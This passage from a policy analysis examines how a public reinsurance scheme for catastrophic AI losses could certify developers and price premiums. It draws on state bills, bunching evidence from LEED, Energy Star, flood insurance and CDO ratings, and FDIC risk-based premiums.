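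Many schemes therefore combine a fixed term with events that reopen the decision. In Connecticut, verifiers must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, such as one to its training data, its intended use or the setting where people use it, and must suspend the pass if necessary. The international rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, summarised by iTeh Standards, provide for special audits between the regular ones and for suspending or withdrawing certification.

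The Connecticut rule shows a difficulty in adapting such schemes to reinsurance. It applies to a model that a verifier has approved, whereas reinsurance covers a developer's losses. A developer could hold a pass for one model while training a far more capable successor and using it only inside the company. A public layer would need either to refuse to cover losses from unverified models or to require a pass for every model above some capability level, including unreleased ones. Refusing to cover those losses would be simpler to administer but would leave the most worrying models uncovered.

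An incident should probably not end a pass automatically, because developers would then have a strong reason to hide incidents. Under a better rule, a reported incident would trigger a new audit and an unreported one would void the pass. Ohio's bill partly does this, since a verified developer that hides newly discovered risks from its verifier can lose its protection in court.

The statute also has to specify when the pass must be valid. Ohio's protection applies if the model had its verification when the plaintiff was injured. That works for a car crash or a faulty product. But suppose thieves steal a model in March, the developer's pass expires in June and the thieves cause a disaster in October. Under Ohio's wording, the developer has no protection, even though its pass was valid when the security failure happened. If the statute used the date of the theft instead, lawyers would have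 to establish when the theft took place, which could be difficult.

### Correcting failures and appealing

Most certification schemes give applicants a chance to fix problems before a final decision. In AIUC-1, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff look for gaps and then help the company close them, and the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. A company may therefore never receive a formal fail. Ohio's bill requires verifiers to withdraw a pass from any developer that does not make the corrections they order, but it lets each verifier set the deadline.

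A correction period is useful because the government learns little about a developer's long-term risk from a fail that the developer can repair in a month. It also reduces the harm done by wrong fails. But if the developer takes the test again, it gets another chance to pass by luck. With the pass mark at 70 and one audit per attempt, a developer that has a true score of 65 and changes nothing has a 52 percent chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 77 percent chance in four.

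The government could instead average every score a developer has received in the past year, so that a lucky result counts for only part of the average. It could also refuse a new audit until the developer showed it had changed something, and then test that change most closely. Averaging is fairer to a developer that did nothing wrong, but it is slow to recognise real improvement. A targeted test would be better when a developer has clearly fixed a serious weakness.

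The drafter must also decide whether cover continues while the developer makes corrections. Ending cover at once would leave people exposed to an uninsured risk, possibly because of an auditor's mistake, but continuing it for long would mean covering a developer that had failed the test. One compromise would be to keep covering models already in use for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, but exclude anything the developer releases in the meantime.

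Unlike a second audit, an appeal is meant to determine whether the auditor applied the rules correctly, and someone other than that auditor should decide it. The American Institute of Steel Construction, which certifies steel companies, lists corrective action, certification decisions and appeals as separate stages in its *Governing Requirements for Certification Programs* (2025). Ohio's bill has no appeal process for a developer that loses its verification.

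Appeals correct only wrongful failures, because developers that wrongly pass will not appeal. A scheme with a generous appeal process therefore becomes more lenient over time unless the government also rechecks some passes at random. The repeat audits in the June federal draft could serve that purpose.

### What a pass buys

The closest American precedent for a government safety test tied to financial protection is the SAFETY Act of 2002. Congress passed it because companies feared lawsuits if their anti-terrorism products failed in an attack. The Department of Homeland Security reviews products and services and grants three levels of approval. The lowest, for promising technology that still needs testing, generally lasts no more than three years. Full designation normally lasts five to eight years and limits what the seller can owe after a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the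 department requires it to carry. Certification requires stronger evidence that the product works as intended, and it gives the seller a presumption of immunity that a plaintiff can defeat only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application to the department.

CSIS wants a federal qualification framework for AI in the style of the SAFETY Act. The Act's three levels of protection would suit a technology with a thin safety record, since a new developer could get limited, temporary protection while it gathered evidence. Its long terms would suit AI badly because models change often. The Act partly deals with this by ending a designation automatically if the seller changes the product in a way that could significantly reduce its safety or effectiveness. But a developer that updates its models every few weeks would have to keep checking whether an update had ended its designation.

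In Connecticut, a pass gives a developer much less. The developer may show it to the court when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, if the harm falls within the scope of the verification. The pass creates no presumption in the developer's favour, and the developer cannot use it against the state. Ohio's bill would protect developers far more, by presuming that a verified developer is not liable. To overcome this presumption, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct, such as misleading its verifier, and that the misconduct had caused the injury. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists committee hearings on 3 and 11 March 2026. At the second, a witness from Fathom, the nonprofit that funded the CSIS paper, spoke in favour of the bill.

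Legal protection and reinsurance put the cost of a disaster on different people. Ohio's presumption may leave injured people without compensation, while under public reinsurance they can still sue and taxpayers pay the largest part of the cost. If a state gave verified developers Ohio's protection and the federal government also reinsured them, the public layer would pay out less often, but only because victims would win fewer cases.

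Of these tests, only AIUC-1 already controls access to insurance for AI. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with an active policy backed by the standard. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often enforce "certain steps in order to get certified". The July industry report suggests that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat some standards as evidence of risk, and perhaps as a minimum requirement for insurance.

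Zeltser's main criticism is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The customer also chooses its auditor and decides which of its products the audit covers. He compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their company would lose money on badly chosen certificates. That is a reasonable answer for ordinary claims, but it would be weaker if the government paid for the largest ones, because AIUC would bear only its own share of a disaster.

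A test for public reinsurance would also need updating as models change. In the law journal article *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes layers much like those in the CSIS plan and would require developers of the most advanced models to carry private insurance. He wants "adaptive eligibility criteria" instead of rigid regulation or a licensing regime that depends on predicting which models will be dangerous.

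Criteria that can change need safeguards. Under Ohio's bill, a verifier could change its test as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the change. In the meantime, the verifier could pass developers under a weaker test. After a rejection, it would have 30 days to correct its plan and decide whether to reassess those developers. A government could avoid this by approving changes before they took effect. It could also apply new criteria only when a pass came up for renewal, so that developers and insurers would know the terms for the length of a policy.

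### When pass-fail beats finer grades

Economists who study certification have found several situations in which reporting only a pass or a fail works better than reporting an exact score, even when the auditor can measure quality precisely. None of this work is about insurance.

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that less precise results can give the public more information when certification is voluntary and costly. Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an audit costs the equivalent of 40 points of reputation. If auditors published exact scores, only developers above 80 would apply. Outsiders would rate all the others at 40, the average for non-applicants, so a developer at 60 would gain only 20 points from an audit that cost 40. If auditors instead set a pass mark of 50 and published no scores, outsiders would rate developers that passed at 75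 and the rest at 25. The developer at 60 would then gain 50 points and apply. Outsiders would learn which half of the range each developer was in, whereas with exact scores they could not tell the bottom four-fifths apart.

This argument applies to a voluntary public layer with expensive audits. It no longer holds if the law requires every large developer to have an audit anyway.

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) gives a less flattering reason why certifiers report so little. In his model, a single certifier charges sellers for certificates. Buyers assume the worst about any seller without one, so sellers will pay even for a certificate that reveals almost nothing. The certifier earns most by setting a minimal standard that nearly every seller meets. Competition between certifiers can force them to reveal more. A government should therefore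 not treat a verifier's preference for simple passes as evidence that simple passes work best.

Robert Costrell's *A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (1994) is about diplomas, but an eligibility test creates similar incentives. Raising the standard makes some students work harder and others give up, while those who would meet it easily have no reason to do more. A pass-fail test can get more effort from people just below the mark than exact grades would, because a small improvement brings a large reward. Such a test works badly when candidates differ widely, as the three developers did. Costrell also finds that policymakers who care more about people with the lowest incomes set lower standards. A government that worried most about uncompensated victims might do the same with AI.

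Andriy Zapechelnyuk's *Optimal Quality Certification* (2020) models a producer that chooses its quality and a regulator that decides what to reveal about it to consumers. Simple rules, including pass-fail, can be best for the regulator, depending on how producers' costs vary. For AI, nobody knows the distribution of these costs well enough to say which rule would be best.

In all four models, the certificate matters because outsiders know nothing else about quality. A government running a public layer could require the auditor's full report and use the findings to set the price. It could still publish only that a developer had passed, which would keep middling developers willing to apply.

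## Bunching just above the pass mark

A pass-fail test creates a notch at the pass mark, so few developers should score just below the mark and many just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and have measured it around tax brackets, appliance labels, green building awards and flood insurance discounts.

Bunching can be good or bad for a reinsurer, depending on how firms reached the pass mark. They may have taken more care, earned points through inexpensive measures that do little to reduce risk, or had a lenient assessor. Only extra care lowers the government's expected losses, but all three produce the same cluster of scores just above the pass mark.

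### How economists detect it

Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a review of this research, distinguishes notches from kinks. At a kink, only the rate of reward or charge changes, as when a government taxes income at 10 percent up to $100,000 and taxes only the dollars above that at 12 percent. At a notch, the total reward or charge jumps. If everyone who earns more than $100,000 pays 12 percent on all their income, a person earning $101,000 keeps $88,880, while a person earning $100,000 keeps $90,000. Nobody who understood such a tax would choose to earn between $100,000 and about $102,300.

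Pakistan had an income tax of this type, and Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined the records of everyone who filed a personal return from 2006 to 2008. Taxpayers clustered just below the cut-offs, the favourable side of a tax notch, and left gaps just above them. But about 90 percent of the wage earners who would have been better off reducing their income to a cut-off did not do so, nor did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in the same position. People with less experience of filing returns were more likely to make this mistake. Large AI developers employ lawyers and compliance staff, so they would probably make it less often.

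To measure a pile-up just above a pass mark, researchers have to estimate how many firms would have been there anyway. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) does this for 5,238 new buildings certified under LEED, a voluntary American scheme that scores how green a building is. In the version studied, a building could earn up to 69 points and needed 26 for basic certification, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum. A building with 39 points was barely greener than one with 38, but only the first could advertise itself as Gold.

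They left out the scores closest to each line, fitted a smooth curve to the rest, and compared the actual number of buildings at each score with the curve. Around the Gold line, the numbers were:

| Score | Actual buildings | Buildings expected from the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (Silver) | 150 | 227 |
| 38 (Silver) | 48 | 155 |
| 39 (Gold) | 523 | 205 |
| 40 (Gold) | 437 | 326 |
| 41 (Gold) | 287 | 380 |

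Across all four levels, there were 798 more buildings than expected at the lowest qualifying score and 215 more at the next score up, together about 19 percent of the total. As a check, the researchers looked for a jump at 43 points, where nothing changes for the builder, and found none.

The estimate depends on the curve. When Matisoff and colleagues left out two scores on each side of a line instead of one, the excess at the lowest qualifying scores rose from 798 to 942. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) criticises a more ambitious use of the method, which infers how strongly people respond to incentives from the size of the excess. That inference needs assumptions about the distribution without the kink or notch, which nobody observes. Still, with 48 buildings on one side of a line and 523 on the other, almost any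 smooth curve would show that builders cared about the line.

### How firms reach the line

Some of the LEED builders probably did build better. Matisoff and colleagues attribute at least 1,570 to 4,190 extra points to the thresholds, or 0.3 to 0.8 of a point per building. Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan (2018), in *For what it's worth*, found that builders who upgraded to the highest levels were more likely to choose features that also benefited them privately. So the prospect of an award persuaded some of them to make improvements that were already in their own interest.

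*Market Implications of Operational Performance Variability* estimates that about a third of LEED buildings are likely misrepresented to the market, because their measured energy use differs from what the designers expected. One likely reason is that energy simulations are too imprecise for the narrow thresholds used to award credits. Many designs also meet only the minimum for their certification level, so they would lose that level if they lost a single credit.

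The council that runs LEED initially denies many credits, so project teams often aim a little above the line in case they lose some. This may explain why the excess extends to the second-lowest passing score.

Refrigerator makers also improved their products, but usually only up to the pass mark. Energy Star is a US government label for products that use much less electricity than the legal maximum. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011 and found two peaks, one at the legal minimum and one at the Energy Star requirement. Few models were much more efficient than the requirement, except when the government had announced a stricter one.

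The government raised the requirement from 10 percent below the legal maximum to 15 percent in 2004 and 20 percent in 2008. Each time, manufacturers moved the second peak to the new line. The more efficient refrigerators do save energy, but Houde (2018) warns in an earlier paper, *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, that a simple label can also crowd out the best products, because a firm gets no extra credit for exceeding the requirement. The riskiest developer in the three-developer example stopped at $40 million of safety spending for the same reason.

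The flood programme offers the best evidence of easily earned points. Since 1990, the US government has run the Community Rating System, which lowers flood insurance premiums in towns and counties that do more than the law requires to limit flood damage. A community earns points for its activities and moves up a class every 500 points. In high-risk areas, each class cuts the premium by another five percentage points, up to 45 percent. Sadiq and Noonan, in *Local capacity and resilience to flooding*, found that communities avoid scores just below the class thresholds and cluster just above them, most clearly at 1,000 and 1,500 points. Too few communities score higher than that to test the remaining thresholds reliably.

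Sadiq and Noonan also compared the points communities earned from active measures, such as buying out homes that flood or keeping land undeveloped, with those from passive measures, which give residents information and are usually cheaper. Communities just below 1,000 points earned about 90 percent of their points from active measures, compared with about 65 percent for those just above. It looks as if communities close to the line used cheap information campaigns to get over it.

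The study compared different communities, so it does not prove that any one of them changed its plans. It also did not measure whether passive measures prevent less damage. At 1,500 points, the drop in the active share was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the communities just above 1,000 points also had lower flood risk, fewer people and much cheaper homes, with an estimated median value of about $62,000, against $141,000 just below the line. The larger discount therefore went to communities with less to lose. In an AI scheme, the equivalent would be a pass mark that drew extra effort mainly from the developers that were already the least dangerous.

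### When the assessor supplies the missing points

A firm can also cross a threshold without doing anything if the assessor raises its score. The most detailed evidence comes from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The issuer of a CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers, and the safest layer bears losses last. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave most of these securities their top grade, AAA. A larger AAA layer made the whole security easier to sell.

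Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the rating agency's own model. The agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its model implied. In a 2009 draft, they reported that the average adjustment was 12.1 percent of the CDO and that 84 percent of adjustments were upward. Adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the weakest model results. For the lowest fifth, the model implied an AAA layer of 42.6 percent, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. For the top fifth, the model implied about 85 percent, and the agency added almost nothing. The adjustments narrowed the gap in AAA share between these two groups from about 43 percentage points to 16.

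Griffin and Tang tested several good reasons an agency might have for overruling its model, including the manager's experience and any insurance on the deal, but these did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests that the model's lower figures had been more accurate. The agency also seems to have relaxed its default standards, since more than nine in ten of the AAA layers on CDOs issued before April 2007 met only its standard for AA, the next grade down.

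The rating agencies had a commercial reason to be generous, because the seller of a CDO could pay a small fee to end its contract and use another agency's rating. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor made more lenient assumptions. Auditors would face similar pressure if AI developers chose and paid them. The pressure would be greatest near a pass mark, where a few points decide whether the client gets cover and an auditor can most easily rationalize giving the client the benefit of the doubt.

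### Many small notches, or none

Using several grades divides one large notch into smaller ones but does not remove the problem. In the three-developer example, the riskiest developer could cut its premium from $400 million to $100 million a year. If an audit gives scores out of 100 and the whole saving depends on one threshold, the point that reaches the threshold is worth $300 million. With four grades and three equally spaced thresholds, the point that reaches each threshold is worth $100 million and every other point is worth nothing. With 31 grades, each threshold is worth $10 million. If the premium falls evenly with the score, every point is worth $3 million and there is no threshold to bunch at.

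Smaller notches still cause bunching. The steps in the Community Rating System are only five percentage points of premium each, but communities cluster above at least two of them. Removing notches works better. In 2008, Pakistan let wage earners choose a second tax schedule with kinks instead of notches, which removed the jumps for anyone who chose the cheaper schedule. Kleven and Waseem found that the pile-ups and gaps disappeared too, and that the new kinks produced at most small pile-ups that could have been chance. This is mildly reassuring, because a smooth premium that levelled off at a minimum charge would have a kink there.

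Firms would still seek easy points under a smooth price, because each point would be worth $3 million to every developer, including those far from any former cutoff. Bunching would vanish from the data while firms continued to pad their scores, and the government would lose an obvious place to look for padding.

Firms can also cluster without a notch. Under the full graded premium in the example, all three developers have the same expected loss of $100 million. Real developers use similar tools and hire from the same pool of people, so similar scores alone would not be suspicious. A cluster is more suspicious if it sits just above a government threshold and the scores just below are missing.

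### Looking for bunching among a handful of developers

The method Matisoff and colleagues used needs thousands of scores. A public AI reinsurer would probably have fewer than ten leading developers, far too few to fit a curve. But it could know something about how accurate its audits are, which allows a different test.

Suppose eight developers take the test, the pass mark is 70 and audit errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier pass-mark example. Whatever a developer's true quality, its reported score would have at most a 12 percent chance of landing between 70 and 73. If the audits were independent, the chance of four or more scores landing there would be at most about 1 percent, so such a result would suggest that developers or auditors were steering the scores.

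The test is reliable only for first-attempt scores. If a developer with a true score of 70 kept retaking the audit until it passed, its final score would fall in that band 24 percent of the time. If all eight did so, the chance of finding four or more in the band would be nearly 10 percent, even if nobody cheated. A cluster could also appear without cheating if a single audit firm made the same mistake at every developer.

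The government could not tell from scores alone why a cluster had formed, so it would need to look at records. Developers keep dated logs of changes to their security settings and internal tools, which an auditor can use to count the controls added in the weeks before the audit. A late fix can be a real improvement if it also covers the systems the auditor did not examine and is still in place three months later.

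Developers may drop some controls after the audit because the controls slow people down. A developer might require two people to approve any copying of its model files, pass the audit, and then let engineers approve their own requests before a busy release. The auditor could see this in the logs, but only if the contract gave it access to them throughout the year. The government could also track numbers that are harder to inflate for one week, such as how many people work on security.

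The flood study suggests that the government should compare where developers just above the mark and those well above it earn their points. If the first group earned far more of its points from written policies, the government should doubt that those who barely passed posed a lower risk. To detect generous scoring, the government could require auditors to record the raw result of each test before scoring it and to explain every adjustment. Repeated upward adjustments for weak developers would resemble the pattern in the CDO ratings.

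### Reducing it

One option is to tell developers what the auditors examine but not how many points each item earns. CDO sellers had free access to the rating agencies' software, so they often knew the likely rating before they applied and could adjust a deal to fit. Secret weights would make it harder for developers to do the same. But a developer refused cover could not check its own result, and a court would struggle to review a decision based on an undisclosed formula. Developers could also hire former auditors who knew the weights, which would favour the richest. Publishing the weights and choosing the test scenarios at random would keep most of the benefit of secrecy while giving a rejected developer something definite to contest.

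Repeat audits can catch controls that developers drop after an earlier audit. *Ocala, Florida, retains Class 3 rating* (The Municipal, 2022) reports that the Community Rating System normally audits communities every five years but audits Ocala every three because of its high rating. An AI scheme could similarly audit developers with the largest premium discounts most often.

How often the program must check depends on how much the cover is worth to each developer. Suppose a developer could save $10 million a year by dropping a control after its audit, but would lose a year's cover if caught. Assume, as before, that each developer would pay only a quarter of its losses without cover. After the required $40 million of spending, cover is worth about $67 million a year to the riskiest developer and $17 million to the least risky. A one-in-four chance of a surprise audit would deter the riskiest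 developer, because its expected loss of about $17 million would exceed the $10 million saving. The least risky developer's expected loss would be only about $4 million, so deterring it would take about a 60 percent chance of an audit.

Choosing only some developers at random may look unfair, particularly since a surprise audit takes up staff time and might delay a release. With so few developers, the government could audit every developer again each year and randomise only the date. It should use a different team from the one that did the first audit. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) found that an agency's ratings division made more favourable assumptions than its surveillance department, which monitored the same securities afterwards and had different financial incentives. CDOs that the ratings division had treated more favourably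 were also more likely to be downgraded later.

A government can also accept bunching and raise the pass mark from time to time, as Energy Star does, so that developers just above it have to improve to keep their cover. Energy Star usually gives a year's notice, which let refrigerator makers redesign their products in time. Even so, 1,193 of the 2,752 refrigerator models that Houde tracked at one large retailer lost the label in April 2008. If the same share of eight AI developers lost their cover, three or four would be uninsured at once. A year's notice may also be too long for fast-changing AI models, but shorter notice would leave developers and insurers less sure of their terms.

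Raising the pass mark over time also gives firms a reason to hide what they can do. Houde raises the possibility that manufacturers hold back efficient designs so that the government will set a weaker requirement. One of eight AI developers could affect the next pass mark by itself, whereas a refrigerator maker is one of many. The government would do better to base increases on outside research into which safeguards work than on the best developer's latest score.

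The most direct remedy is for the government to phase in cover between 60 and 80 points, instead of giving full cover at 70 and none at 69. If full cover was worth $268 million a year to the riskiest developer, each point in that range would be worth about $13 million. A developer would then have no reason to concentrate its effort on one particular point, and an auditor who added a point would give away much less. Audit errors would also do less damage, because a two-point error near 70 would change a tenth of the cover instead of all of it.

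Phasing in cover could leave victims with less compensation. If a developer with a score of 70 caused a disaster for which the public layer would normally pay $40 billion, the government would pay $20 billion, and the developer might be unable to pay the rest. The government could instead offer full cover from 60 points and phase out a surcharge between 60 and 80. A notch would remain at 60, but developers would gain little by crossing it if the surcharge there were close to the value of the cover. Either version would also give more developers a reason to appeal their scores. A developer at 75, which has no reason to appeal under a single pass mark, could save money by winning back a point or two, so the scheme would need a quick and cheap way to settle small disputes.

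## Turning audit findings into a premium

Any graded premium, such as a surcharge that shrinks as a developer's score rises, needs a price for each point. Staff at the public reinsurer would have to convert an auditor's findings into a dollar amount, relying on little more than judgement at several steps.

### From findings to a bill

Suppose auditors look at three ways a developer could cause an extreme loss: thieves steal its model files, criminals misuse its models, or a model escapes control. The reinsurer believes that theft accounts for 60 percent of the average developer's expected loss, misuse for 30 percent and escape for 10 percent, and it uses these shares as weights. The auditors give one developer 60 points out of 100 on theft and 80 on both misuse and escape, so its weighted average is 68.

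The weights are the least certain part of the calculation. A good weight reflects how much a safeguard lowers expected losses, and nobody has measured that for AI. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites an IBM study in which 97 percent of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application had no access controls on their AI systems. To justify a heavy weight on access controls, an insurer would also need to know what share of companies without a breach lacked them.

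Bank regulators have had similar trouble. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, has charged riskier banks more since 1993. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes how it chose its weights. In 2006 it wanted to predict which banks would fail, but too few had failed in recent years, so it predicted which banks supervisors would downgrade. In 2011 it ranked large banks by risk, relying heavily on its own experts' judgement, and picked the financial measures that best predicted the ranking. An AI reinsurer covering fewer than ten developers could not fit a statistical model, so a panel of experts would probably have to set the weights directly.

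The reinsurer next converts the scores into relative risk, which is a developer's expected loss per unit of activity divided by the average developer's. Suppose a score of 70 means average risk and each 10-point drop doubles the risk. The weighted average score of 68 then implies a relative risk of 1.15. This is too low because averaging the scores first lets the good scores on misuse and escape offset too much of the risk from weak protection against theft. The reinsurer should convert each score before averaging, which gives 2 for theft, 0.5 each for misuse and escape, and a weighted relative risk of 1.4.

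Audits make mistakes, so the reinsurer should charge for only part of the difference between a developer's audited risk and the average. With a premium slope of 0.5, it charges for half the difference, so a developer with a relative risk of 1.4 pays 1.2 times the average rate. The rate applies to the developer's exposure, the amount of activity that could lead to a loss, measured here by AI revenue. If the public layer expects to lose 1 cent for each dollar that the average developer earns from AI, a developer that earns $20 billion a year from AI pays $200 million × 1.2, or $240 million.

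The premium also includes a loading, which pays for running costs and audits and allows for estimates that turn out too low. Private insurers load new risks heavily. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. If the yearly chance of a total loss were 1 percent, the AI price would be six to ten times the expected loss. A government could charge far less because it can borrow after a bad year. A flat loading of $20 million would bring the bill in the example to $260 million. A percentage loading would also make the developer's premium rise more steeply with expected loss.

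Which activity to count as exposure is a harder choice than it looks:

- Accountants already check revenue, but a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use, or gives its models away, earns little from them.
- Computing power roughly tracks how capable a model is. A charge on it would also make safety testing more expensive, because testing uses computing power too.
- Deployment, such as the number of AI agents that can act on outside systems, comes closest to the risk of misuse but is the hardest to count.

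Firms shift their activity towards whatever a premium formula leaves out. Until 2011 the FDIC charged banks on their domestic deposits, so a bank could cut its bill by raising money in other ways. Congress then widened the base to roughly all of a bank's liabilities. Garnett and colleagues cite a Bank for International Settlements study which found that American banks, particularly large ones, moved from less stable wholesale funding back to deposits. US branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect, made no such shift. A premium based on AI revenue could similarly encourage developers to keep powerful models in-house, so the reinsurer should also count unreleased models.

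Most schemes limit how high or low a premium can go. A cap protects a struggling firm from a bill it can't pay, but it can also remove the firm's reason to improve. In the three-developer example, the riskiest developer pays $239 million in safety spending and premium combined under the full graded premium. If the government capped the premium at $200 million, that developer would save money by paying the cap and spending nothing on safety. The total cost to society would rise from $508 million to $669 million. A cap of $250 million would do no harm in this case.

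Finally, the contract must say when the reinsurer can change the price, because a developer might finish a much more capable model three months after its audit. If an insurer has made a material error in its data, Pool Re, Britain's government-backed terrorism reinsurer, may reset the premium or the retention mid-contract to what accurate data would have produced (Pool Re, 2024). An AI contract could allow similar resets after listed events, such as a new model above some capability level or the public release of model files. Pool Re also smooths its price changes, which would suit AI less well. If half of a change arrived a year late, a developer that replaces its models every few months would have little reason to care about the delayed half.

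### How steep the price should be

Imagine that auditors put one developer's expected loss well above the average. Part of the gap is real and part is bad luck in the audit. If the reinsurer charged for the whole gap, it would tend to overcharge developers with bad results and undercharge those with good ones. The slope that makes the premium match the true expected loss, on average, for developers with a given audit result is:

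b = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of audit error)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula assumes that audit errors have nothing to do with a developer's true risk.

The three developers' expected losses have a standard deviation of about $125 million before any extra spending on safety. If audit errors have the same standard deviation, b is 0.5. Four independent audits cut the error variance to a quarter, which raises b to 0.8. If half of the error variance came from mistakes that all four auditors shared, b would reach only 0.62.

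If a graded premium rises by a full dollar for each dollar of expected loss, a developer will spend on safety until its remaining expected loss is $100 million. If the premium rises by b dollars instead, the developer will stop when its remaining expected loss is $100 million divided by b, so it will stop sooner under a flatter premium.

| Premium slope b | Extra spending by the riskiest, middle and least risky developer | Expected losses | Total cost |
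|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect audit) | 139, 69, 0 | 300 | 508 |
| 0.8 (four independent audits) | 116, 47, 0 | 350 | 513 |
| 0.62 (four audits with shared mistakes) | 90, 21, 0 | 425 | 536 |
| 0.5 (one audit) | 69, 0, 0 | 500 | 569 |
| 0.25 (error variance three times the true variance) | 0, 0, 0 | 700 | 700 |

*Illustrative figures, in $ million a year.*

Losses grow quickly as the slope flattens. Lowering the slope from 1 to 0.8 loses $5 million, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 loses $131 million. At 0.25, even the riskiest developer would save only $1 million in premium from its first $1 million of safety spending, so no developer has a reason to start, and the graded premium does no better than a flat one. The best single pass-fail requirement, at $554 million, beats a graded premium with a slope below about 0.54, although that figure assumes the test makes no errors.

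The formula gives the most accurate price but not the strongest incentive. A developer that cared only about its average bill would spend the full $139 million at a slope of 1 even if the audits were noisy, because the errors would cancel out. But with only one audit, that slope would give the middle developer, whose true expected loss is $200 million, a bill below $75 million or above $325 million about a third of the time. In a voluntary scheme, developers with unlucky audits would leave and those with lucky ones would stay, so the reinsurer would lose money. A steeper slope also means that each padded point cuts the premium by more.

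Even accurate pricing makes safe developers subsidise dangerous ones, because auditors cannot tell them apart well enough. With a slope of 0.5, and before any developer changes its behaviour, the riskiest pays $317 million on average when it should pay $400 million, and the least risky pays $167 million when it should pay $100 million.

Recalculating the slope every year could also undermine the scheme. At a slope of 0.8, the developers end up with expected losses of $125 million, $125 million and $100 million. These are so close that nearly all the variation in their audit results is error, and the formula gives a slope of about 0.03. If the reinsurer adopted that slope, the developers would stop the extra spending and the old differences would return. The government would do better to calculate the slope once, from how much developers would differ without the scheme, and keep it for several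 years. Developers with nearly identical risk would then pay different premiums because of audit error, and they would complain.

All this depends on knowing the audit error, which the government would have to measure by repeating audits.

### Care that auditors cannot see

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, higher pay for those tasks draws effort away from the others. Their best-known example is paying teachers according to test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed wage can work better than performance pay in such a job, even though the employer can measure part of the work.

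A graded premium that rewards access controls but not good release decisions can fall while the public layer's expected loss rises. If a developer moves ten people from reviewing releases to tightening access controls, the expected loss from theft might fall by $20 million while the expected loss from rushed releases rises by $30 million. At a slope of 0.5, the premium falls by $0.50 for each dollar cut from the expected loss from theft. The developer's premium therefore falls by $10 million, while the public layer's expected loss rises by a net $10 million.

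The severity of this problem depends on whether measured and unmeasured care compete for the same people. A developer that hired ten new security engineers would improve measured care without reducing unmeasured care. The largest developers have plenty of money, but experienced safety staff and senior managers' attention are scarce, so the two kinds of care quite likely compete.

The FDIC faced a version of this problem in 2006. The amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad is a sign of its condition, but the FDIC left it out of its premium formula. A bank could have lowered its premium by setting aside less, which would have made it weaker. An AI reinsurer should also drop a measure if the easiest way to improve it makes a developer less safe. The number of serious incidents a developer reports is an obvious candidate, since the easiest way to reduce it is to report fewer.

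The reinsurer could also make the premium depend less on measures that draw effort away from unmeasured precautions, or base it on the results of broader tests. For example, a simulated theft by a hired team tests many safeguards at once, so it is harder to raise the score by shifting effort from one safeguard to another. No test of this kind exists for the quality of a release decision.

### What deposit insurance shows about grades and prices

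For nearly sixty years every American bank paid the same rate for deposit insurance. After many banks failed in the 1980s, Congress ordered the FDIC to charge according to risk. From 1993 the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups based on their capital (which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) and their supervisors' ratings. The safest group paid 23 cents a year for every $100 of domestic deposits, and the riskiest paid 31 cents.

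The FDIC combined supervisors' judgement with capital measures for two reasons. It thought supervisors knew more about a bank's risk than its published accounts showed, and it wanted a weak bank to pay a lower premium as soon as its capital improved, without waiting for a supervisor's opinion. AI auditors could similarly supplement a yearly judgement with a few figures that a developer can prove every quarter.

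When the FDIC applied the risk groups to data from 1985 to 2000, 0.77 percent of banks in the safest group failed within five years, compared with 28.84 percent in the riskiest. The riskiest banks failed about 37 times as often but paid only about a third more. Garnett and colleagues give two reasons for the narrow range of premiums. The insurance fund needed refilling, and most of the money had to come from safe banks because most banks were safe. The FDIC also feared that very high premiums would push weak banks into failure.

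The fund reached its target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits in the mid-1990s, and a 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks while the fund stayed at that level. More than 95 percent of banks then paid nothing for about ten years. In a 2000 options paper, the FDIC complained that most banks paid nothing when they were doing well and high premiums when the industry was weak and banks were failing. In 2005 its chairman told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks, with $262 billion in deposits, had never paid a premium.

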